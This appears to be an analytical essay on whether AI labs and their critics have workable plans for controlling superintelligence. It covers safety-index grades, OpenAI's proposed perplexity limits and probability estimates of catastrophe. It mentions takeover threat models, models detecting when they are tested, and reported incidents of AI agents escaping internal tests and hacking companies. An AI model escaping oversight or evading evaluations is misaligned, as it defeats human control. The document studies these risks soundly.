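They also told Krier that, while writing out the scenario in detail, they repeatedly found that two ideas they liked were incompatible and they had to choose between them. Critics of big plans tend to overlook this benefit, which doesn't depend on anyone carrying out the plan.

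### A roadmap that branches

A plan can be detailed and still allow for surprises. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, also wrote an alignment roadmap to go with it. They call it a very rough draft. The roadmap is for Plan C, in which there is no deal and a careful company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it and separates the company's overall course from its technical work.

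By default, the company keeps improving its models until they could take over safety research if it could trust them. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Finally, it puts them in charge of developing their successors and leaves them the rest of the lead to work with.

Greenblatt and Larsen list what would change this. With an unusually long lead, the company could pause sooner. It could also slow down earlier if its security was poor and Chinese developers were making progress mostly by copying stolen American work, because those developers would then slow down too. It might continue past the usual stopping point if it could still control more capable models and those models would speed up the research. If the company wasn't sure it could control its models even up to that point, Greenblatt and Larsen would still accept some of the danger of continuing, to save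 time for the work before the handover.

Some branches avoid the handover. The company could stop and let its competitors overtake it, which Josh Clymer had called "self-destruction". Greenblatt and Larsen think people may look back on this as the obviously moral choice, but they expect chief executives to refuse. Another option is to copy human brains into computers so that people could think as fast as AIs. One of the two guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort even with powerful AI to help, and considers it almost hopeless under Plan C.

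This is close to what Rob Bensinger asked labs for in 2022, and it gives them more ways out than Anthropic's three scenarios did. But nearly all the branches require the company to know how capable its models are and how far it can trust them, and Anthropic has had great trouble measuring much simpler thresholds. The authors write that the most likely result of following the roadmap is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a few months is so little time, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

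### Todd's list

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has no idea whether AI will stay an ordinary technology or become superintelligent within a few years. He would oppose Plan A in the first case and lean towards it in the second. He therefore puts his own effort into things he thinks are clearly worth doing in either case, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. He also suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines almost without noticing.

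In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, notes that some people want an indefinite pause while others want America to win the race, and he would prefer not to base a plan on either position. He looks for measures that are helpful, or at least roughly neutral, from many different perspectives. From these he picks 11 priorities that are the most neglected relative to how much good they might do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He says that no single solution guarantees survival, but that together the measures could make it much more likely.

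Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a similar exercise about jobs. In July 2026, Partnership on AI brought 46 people from labs, unions and other organisations to Washington to study two very different futures and look for actions that would be worth taking that year under either one.

Todd's list resembles Karnofsky's playbook, but while Karnofsky asked whether a measure would help if other measures failed, Todd asks whether it would help if other people's views of AI were right. Todd's test is hard to pass, and some of his priorities pass it more easily than others.

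| Priority | Work that Todd suggests | Who might still object |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the worst pandemic risks | Testing wastewater for new diseases, stockpiling better masks, cleaning indoor air | Almost nobody |
| Make the labs secure | Better protection against theft of models | Few people, though Plan A would publish much of what labs now keep secret |
| Speed up alignment and control research | Better tests for misaligned behaviour | People who think this research also makes AI more powerful |
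| Prepare for a slowdown | Ways to verify a pause, talks between Chinese and Western researchers | People who think any slowdown is a mistake |
| Keep power balanced | More AI expertise in countries such as Britain and Japan, perhaps even a leading lab | Supporters of Plan S, who don't want another competitor |

The last two measures are contested. Todd can say that preparing for a slowdown commits nobody to having one, but a critic of slowdowns would answer that preparations make one more likely, which is why Todd wants them. He based the list on what the people he most respects in the field agree on. They probably disagree with each other less than the public does, so "many perspectives" may cover a narrower range of views than it suggests. He admits that every measure could easily make things worse and that anyone confident their own work is helpful is wrong, and he includes improving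 the list as his eleventh priority.

His other priorities include outside testing, so that no company can start an intelligence explosion in secret, and emergency plans with a way to switch off the computers an escaped AI is using. He also wants people to prepare for questions that would follow success, such as how to treat digital minds, which he says only tens of people work on.

### What would a funder do?

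A foundation that followed Plan A would first fund the work the deal depends on. Kokotajlo wants technical people to develop monitoring devices, equipment that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models, and ways to audit a company without exposing its customers' data. Installing the first devices would cost several billion dollars, more than most foundations could afford, but they could pay for prototypes. He wants policy staff to work on tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting how much computing power companies spend on research. One version of that limit would reserve 80 per cent of computing power for customers.

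A foundation that followed Todd would probably not support that limit, because people who want America to move faster would see it as harmful. It would pay for wastewater monitoring, which does nothing to bring about a deal. It would still fund verification, since Todd says a pause won't be practical unless each side can check that the other is complying. Alexander has recommended grants to groups working on monitoring equipment, and Todd's method would support the same grants.

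The two approaches also differ on when to spend. Plan A's equipment has to be ready before a president wants it, so most of the money should be spent now. Todd would also spend heavily now, but he wants people to keep some money and computing power available at very short notice, so they can use AI on these problems as soon as it is good enough.

Greenblatt roughly estimates the takeover risk at 45 per cent as things are and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. By those numbers, a grant that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would cut the overall risk by 0.38 points. A grant from Todd's list would do equally well if it lowered the 45 per cent to about 44.6. Nobody can measure effects that small, so a funder would have to judge which is more believable. The Plan A grant is also much more of a gamble, because the plan's own authors see at least an 80 per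 cent chance that the deal it was meant for never happens. A large foundation that makes hundreds of grants can accept that more easily than someone choosing a career.

A detailed plan can also show a funder what is missing. Plan A, for example, includes a heavy tax on AI persuasion. When Krier called the tax absurd, the authors admitted they didn't love the idea and said finding a better one was among their top recommendations for future work. A funder could learn from Todd's list that persuasion was neglected, but not that a scheme for the 2030s depended on somebody solving it.

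## 2024–2026: Outside experts grade the labs, and the labs propose limits

Critics who say the labs have no plan have usually read what the labs publish. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute has asked panels of outside experts to read this material and grade what they find. No company has yet earned a C or better for existential safety, the category that covers how a company would control AI at least as capable as people.

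### How the institute grades a company

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute chose them mainly because they had built some of the most capable models and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

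Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays people to find faults in its models or protects employees who report dangers. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and from a 35-question survey sent to all nine companies, five of which completed it. Staff then gave the evidence to seven volunteer reviewers. Most are academics, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who helped set up research at Britain's AI Security Institute. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

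The indicators fall into six categories. Reviewers graded only the categories they knew well, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers (an A is 4, a D is 1 and an F is 0), averaged them within each category, and then averaged the six results to get an overall grade. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade, so a company with an F in it and an A in everything else would still get a B+.

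One of the four indicators for existential safety is whether the company has published a credible, detailed strategy. The others are how it monitors and controls the models its own staff use, how much safety research it publishes, and how much it helps outside researchers. In 2026 the reviewers found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They ranked these three above the rest only because of their safety research and their support for outside researchers, so the labs' grades are slightly higher than their plans alone would justify.

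### Four sets of grades

| Edition | Companies | Grades for existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | Only Ds and Fs |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | None above D |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | None above D, and five Fs |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D for Google DeepMind, and six Fs |

The institute writes on its web page and in the full report that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety in the 2026 edition. That is true but misleading, because the highest grade in the report's scorecard was a D+. The report also gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The C is correct, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3.

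In summer 2025 one reviewer wrote that no company had anything like a "coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. That winter the reviewers again found that nobody had a robust strategy for controlling AI smarter than people, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the July 2026 grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous". He welcomed chief executives' recent talk of coordinating a pause, but said they still weren't telling people how unprepared they were.

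Russell wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million, which he says is what regulators require of nuclear reactors. He complains that companies admit the risk could be one in ten or worse. Even a one in ten chance spread evenly over a century would be about 100,000 times the yearly risk Russell would allow. No lab could pass his test today, however good its plan, because nobody can estimate how often a superintelligence will fail in the way engineers can for a reactor, from what they know about its parts.

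The rise from a D to a D+ is probably too small to mean much. If four reviewers each give a company a D, and one is replaced by someone who gives it a C+, the average rises from 1.0 to about 1.3 and the company gets a D+ without changing its practices. The institute did add a reviewer in 2026. The grades could also stay flat while companies improved, if reviewers expected more of them as AI became more capable.

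### Missing or inadequate?

The reviewers mix two criticisms, that a lab has no plan and that its plan would not work. The panel found that Anthropic had no explicit strategy, yet one reviewer called its plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The second criticism is milder, but a reviewer who makes it should explain what would go wrong.

One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A lab might find out that its model was plotting something and still not know how to train a model that wouldn't. The reviewer added that interpretability covers only the model's internals, not how people use it. This is a fair criticism of a lab that relies on interpretability alone, though detection could still prevent harm if the lab was willing to shut the model down.

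Another reviewer objected to making alignment the main strategy. The worst harms so far include cyberattacks and cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide, and the reviewer thought alignment had arguably worked "too well" in these cases because the models were so accommodating to their users. These harms are a good reason to want other safeguards as well, but they are weak evidence about a superintelligence with aims of its own, the danger most of the labs' critics have in mind.

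The panel was harsher about the Chinese companies, which it accused of "complete passivity" for leaving existential safety to their government. Relying on the government might be reasonable if it had a strategy for existential safety, but the Future of Life Institute found that China had no binding national rules that explicitly deal with the risks of the most advanced AI.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, blames competition. In an interview reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), he said that even companies with the best intentions have a reason to release products before their rivals do. If he is right, a better strategy document would achieve little by itself, because the company that wrote it would still have to keep up with its rivals.

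### How much the grades can prove

The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with a poor strategy from one that keeps a good strategy secret. It also has to assume that what companies report about themselves is true. The grades are strong evidence that no leading lab has published a strategy this panel finds convincing, but much weaker evidence about what the labs would do in an emergency.

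The panel has only seven reviewers, and fewer may have graded any one category. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. An average of D could mean that three reviewers all gave a D, or that one gave a B and the other two gave an F.

The institute also campaigns on the subject, and says it publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for completing its survey and the other for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organised. Neither counts towards the existential safety grade. The choice of reviewers may influence that grade more, since several are prominent for their worries about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Someone who doesn't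 expect superintelligence soon might not mark a company down for having no plan to control it. But it is fair to ask the leading labs how they would control it, since they say they are trying to build it.

Outsiders can learn more if a lab gives them internal access, but they may not be able to publish what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on a good deal, whereas they can check much of the evidence behind the index.

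Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The concern about concentrated power is serious, but Mistral's argument is a weak reply to the F for existential safety, because people who can add controls to a downloaded model can usually remove them too.

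Tegmark said the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that companies show they care by answering the survey. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. The survey may well have made companies more open, but their existential safety grades have hardly improved.

### Plans for the day after a disaster

In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for what might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack big enough to cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios but don't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic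 declined to comment.

The preparation Curi describes is mostly political. The companies expect voters and politicians to turn against them, and they are trying to educate members of Congress before that happens. Executives don't think regulation can pass yet, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will reach for after the first disaster. Scott Alexander published Plan A for much the same reason, saying that politicians in a crisis use whatever plan is ready. Lawmakers could benefit from the companies' knowledge, but the companies also have an interest in how strict the laws are.

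This kind of planning could matter a great deal after a disaster that society can recover from, but it wouldn't make the disaster less likely unless some of the laws pass early. If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody would be left to carry out the plan.

A disaster could also begin inside a company. Curi mentions the possibility of a swarm of AI agents breaking out of an internal test. The index's reviewers had complained that companies rarely examine the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. The institute recommended checking for these risks before internal use, and such checks would do more to prevent an escape than briefing Congress.

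### OpenAI proposes a limit

Earlier that year Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these offers depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. It added that nobody had defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

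OpenAI then began to fill these gaps. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which suggested a way to measure progress that all developers could use to set shared limits. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

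Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They say both continuing and setting limits would help keep people in control of the future.

In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A lab could eventually pass every limit, but the limits could still hold it back until it was ready if the required proof was demanding and someone other than the lab judged it. A driving test works in a similar way. Most people who want to drive eventually pass, but the test keeps some of them off the road until they are ready.

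### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity for that token is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely options. Researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen before. A lower score means better predictions.

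They usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss. OpenAI's figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure back into a number of options, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as AI researchers normally do.

| Model | Loss | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
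| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to have further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Small improvements in the score have accompanied large changes in what models can do. The next step, from 0.76 to 0.70, is smaller than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, partly because models will be better at noticing when someone is testing them.

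He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind was already looking for such a successor in 2025.

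Perplexity is attractive partly because it takes account of better algorithms. If developers agreed to limit computing power instead, a company that learned to train twice as efficiently could build a much better model without breaking the agreement. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason, but wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

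Perplexity is less suited to Altman and Brockman's principle. They want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and people are far worse at that than these models. No perplexity score corresponds to matching a human expert, so developers would have to learn from experience which abilities tend to appear at which scores.

### Kaplan's reply

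On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes its models' perplexity look lower. Suppose two equally good models each give a certain word a probability of one in four. One reads the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other reads it as two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, so its perplexity per token is 2. Developers could avoid this problem by testing their models on the same text and measuring perplexity per character.

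On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with others on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

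These drawbacks are connected. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Loss measures only what the model learned in the first stage, so a lab that had reached the limit could put its effort into the second. Its models would become more capable while their official score stayed the same.

A limit on loss alone could be worse than no limit, because it might move developers away from the kind of training that Holden Karnofsky found encouraging in 2023 and towards the kind he feared would teach models to fool their supervisors.

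Pachocki has a partial defence, since he also asked for other measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are much closer than perplexity to Kaplan's main concern, which is that AI might start improving itself without human oversight.

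AI's share of the research is closely related to the danger but hard to measure. METR found that much of the evidence about AI's role in Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could see all of it. Perplexity is a precise measure, but it is only loosely related to the danger. A workable limit would probably need both kinds of measure, and developers would have to agree in advance on what to do if the two gave conflicting results.

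### A stopping rule

OpenAI's proposal contains some of what a plan needs. Its goal is to keep people in control of the future, and Pachocki states an important assumption, that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. But the only step is to stop at each limit until the safeguards are good enough. Pachocki leaves the industry to settle the first limit and the milestone, and he doesn't explain how researchers will reach that milestone in time or why it would be enough.

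It is better described as a stopping rule, which many of the labs' earlier documents lacked. Anthropic's three scenarios from 2023 had none, and the company struggled to tell when a model had crossed the danger thresholds it set later. A lab can at least tell when its model reaches a certain perplexity. OpenAI has outlined what would start a pause and what would end it, two of the three things that the Future of Life Institute said were missing. The third, who would decide, is still a problem because Pachocki describes an industry standard, and labs have already weakened their own promises to pause.

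An industry standard also binds only the companies that accept it. Four of the nine companies in the index didn't answer a questionnaire in 2026, and they may be just as unwilling to let rivals limit their models. Dario Amodei proposes legislation to address this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines principles that include audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. An American law could bind xAI without its consent, but would have much less power over DeepSeek or Alibaba.

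The preparations for a disaster are meant to influence what Congress does afterwards. A company could do that without making its models any safer, so these preparations are not a plan for superintelligence either.

OpenAI's stopping rule and Amodei's legislation would complement each other fairly well. The rule would define when developers should stop, the evaluators could check that they had, and the law would cover companies that hadn't agreed to the rule. Together they would come closer to a shared plan than anything the labs had offered before. OpenAI calls its proposal a starting point, which seems right, since even together the two would need an agreement with China and a way to make alignment research succeed during a pause.

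## The assumptions that divide the two sides

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel invited two researchers to debate how soon superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, thinks it more likely than not that AI will rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, of Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20 per cent. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected, including that the world needs "a plan that actually makes sense". Erdil's colleague Rohin Shah thinks people in AI safety have made the word "plan" useless. Erdil and Shah may not disagree, because they may mean different things by the word.

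Asking two people what they would each do next month is one way to find out whether they really disagree. A critic who demands a plan and a researcher who refuses to write one might both list their main assumptions, test them and change course when one fails, in which case they disagree only about the word "plan". If one would stop training the next model and the other would carry on, they hold different beliefs about the world.

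Most of the real differences come from five cruxes. A person who changed their mind about a crux would also change their overall conclusion.

### Alternatives or links in a chain

Suppose four independent efforts each have a 30 per cent chance of success. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

If any one success is enough, the world fails only when all four efforts fail. The chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of success. If all four have to succeed, the chance of success is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. Abandoning one effort lowers the chance of success to 66 per cent in the first case and to zero in the second.

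Efforts that look separate may also fail together. Suppose all four depend on one assumption that has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each effort has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, all four fail. Each effort therefore still has a 30 per cent chance of working overall.

| | Any one success is enough | All four must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent efforts | 76% | 0.8% |
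| The same, with one abandoned | 66% | 0% |
| Four efforts that share a doubtful assumption | 49% | 6.5% |

The shared assumption removes much of the benefit of having alternatives. It improves the odds in the right-hand column, because successes now tend to occur together, but those odds are still very poor.

Defenders of distributed effort usually have something like the left-hand column in mind, and people who want a plan have something like the right-hand one. Real cases mix the two. Suppose two of the four efforts are ways to align AI, the other two are ways to stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI, and the world needs one success of each kind. Each pair has a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, so the overall chance is 26 per cent. Abandoning one effort cuts it to 15 per cent. If all four teams work on alignment, their chance of solving it is 76 per cent, but the overall chance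 is zero because nobody is working to stop dangerous deployment.

In this mixed case, somebody has to make sure that people are doing both kinds of work, but the alignment teams can choose their own methods. This requires much less coordination than a shared plan for the whole field, but more than people get by choosing their projects separately.

Paul Christiano's views combine the two structures. In 2022 he stressed that any one of several hopes for alignment might be enough. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said he now thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That still leaves room for several approaches. But Christiano also thinks the labs will probably have to slow down, and that their security is too weak for them to do so safely. If a lab held back a very powerful model, somebody might steal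 it or the methods used to build it. He therefore wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. On this view, alignment has several possible solutions, but the time to find one depends on a slowdown, and the slowdown depends on security. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself in the interview.

Some evidence also suggests that efforts in the field are less independent than they look. *Have we already lost?* estimates that most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic, and its author worries that the pursuit of profit or status might distort the company's thinking. One commenter gave two reasons why technical researchers gather around the big labs without anyone telling them to. Many of the behaviours that worry them don't occur in small models, and the labs don't publish everything, so an outsider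 may spend months finding something a lab already knows.

Defenders of separate efforts should reconsider if hardly anyone is working on a task that is necessary and has no substitute, which may be true of the deployment problem. Critics who want a plan would have less reason to worry if one success made the others unnecessary. An alignment method would come close to doing this if it were so useful, and took so few resources, that every developer adopted it unprompted.

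The two sides do disagree, but people exaggerate the disagreement when some are talking about a single lab and others about the whole field. A lab that wants to release a model safely has to train it well, test it, secure it and monitor how people use it, and a failure at any of these stages can make the release unsafe. The field as a whole has more alternatives if one effort fails. Someone can therefore consistently want every lab to have a plan without wanting one for the whole field.

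### Will the evidence come in time?

Defenders of iteration expect to learn which approaches work and then switch to them. Suppose exactly one of two approaches is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A lab that commits to one now has an 80 per cent chance of success if it chose correctly and no chance if it didn't, so its overall chance is 40 per cent. A lab that splits its effort has a 60 per cent chance if it learns clearly which approach is right while it can still switch, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise.

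If the chance of a timely signal is p, splitting succeeds with probability 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.3p. This exceeds 0.4 when p is more than one third.

The threshold also depends on how good the lab's foresight is. If the lab has reason to be 60 per cent confident in one approach, committing to it gives a 48 per cent chance of success, and splitting does better only if a timely signal is more than 60 per cent likely. At 75 per cent confidence, splitting can't do better even if the signal is certain to come.

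A lab that can't tell the approaches apart and doesn't expect a signal has no good choice, since committing gives it 40 per cent and splitting gives it even less. Its best hope is more time, which would make a signal more likely to come before it has to choose. This may be why people who think alignment is very hard and don't trust any existing method often argue for a pause instead of a particular research plan.

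Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the likelihood of what researchers call a software-only singularity, and how much time is left depends largely on whether one happens. In this scenario, AI systems find ways to get more out of the same chips and data, which produces better AI systems that find further improvements, so quickly that the world might get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will take over AI research completely in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

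They agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, but the difference could still affect what a lab should do. Suppose a timely signal is 70 per cent likely without such an explosion and 10 per cent likely with one. Someone who shares Erdil's 20 per cent estimate of an explosion should then put the chance of a timely signal at 58 per cent and split the effort. Someone who thinks an explosion is 60 per cent likely gets 34 per cent, which is almost exactly the break-even point. If an explosion is 70 per cent likely, the chance of a timely signal is 28 per cent, and committing is better.

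Other recent estimates differ at least as much. Christiano told Patel that there may be a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Patel expects it by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on both whether and when AI could keep improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that progress has been faster than even people who expected fast progress had predicted. If so, anyone relying on having plenty of time should allow for progress being faster than predicted again.

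A warning is also useless unless people hear about it and act. The events of 2026 give some idea of how long this takes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI to May. The agents began hacking other companies in July, and OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month. Outsiders learned in August that the incidents were much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien have been predicting trouble for years, and their account reflects that. But if their dates are right, the public waited more than two months for the first warning, which would be a large part of the time available if superintelligence were a year away.

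After incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Dario Amodei and others in the industry called for a slower pace, but President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls were worded differently and don't show how much of the concern came from the incidents. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's proposed limits both came later that autumn, though Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The year's warnings may have contributed to some voluntary steps, but they had not led to an enforced slowdown.

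People also drew different lessons from the same events. Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), discussed the incidents in an October interview and still thought the pessimists were wrong (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). If informed people can reach opposite conclusions from a signal, it is not clear in the sense the calculation requires.

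Larger disasters might be more persuasive but could come too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 31 per cent chance by 2035, so anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can't count on such a warning. The experts thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Either might persuade a government to regulate AI, but a lab wouldn't necessarily learn from it which alignment method works.

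Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument in the discussion was that people who pause now "still won't understand what's at stake". A later pause might have more support and rest on better evidence. Christiano, by contrast, doubts that the labs' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

Some of these disagreements may be settled soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's forecast should lose credibility if people are still doing much of the labs' research in 2028, and Erdil's should if a lab's algorithms suddenly start improving several times faster without more chips. A separate question is whether institutions respond to incidents. The case for iteration would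 be much stronger if an incident led a lab to give up something expensive within weeks.

### How likely is a good outcome anyway?

Karnofsky's case for a playbook depends on the world having a fair chance of avoiding disaster by default. Recent estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to about 50 per cent, partly because people are estimating different things.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023. Individual estimates from people at the labs come from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and Shendruk's *Stop trusting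 the extinction math* (2026), which quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the institute's panel | AI catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16% |
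| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone within a decade | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Paul Christiano, as Mowshowitz summarises him | Disaster if labs go as fast as they can | 50% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Nearly the same question as in 2023 | Median between 40% and 60% |

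Christiano's estimate for a single year is as high as the median expert's estimate for the rest of the century if progress is rapid. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because AI could take power without killing a tenth of humanity. But the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2030 at only 1 per cent, even if progress is rapid, so the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

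The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably made its estimates higher. The wording of the question also affects the answers. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers simply what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the result as "a very different story" from the familiar one about extinction. Even so, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. They may want that because of fraud, unemployment or war rather than extinction.

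Shendruk objects that such estimates have no data behind them and only sound scientific. Indeed, nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. The conditions attached to the figures are also easily lost in repetition. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which Shendruk's own article restates as "by 2030". But someone choosing between a playbook and a plan only needs an estimate precise enough to show whether the chance of a good outcome is close to zero. None of the estimates in the table implies that it is.

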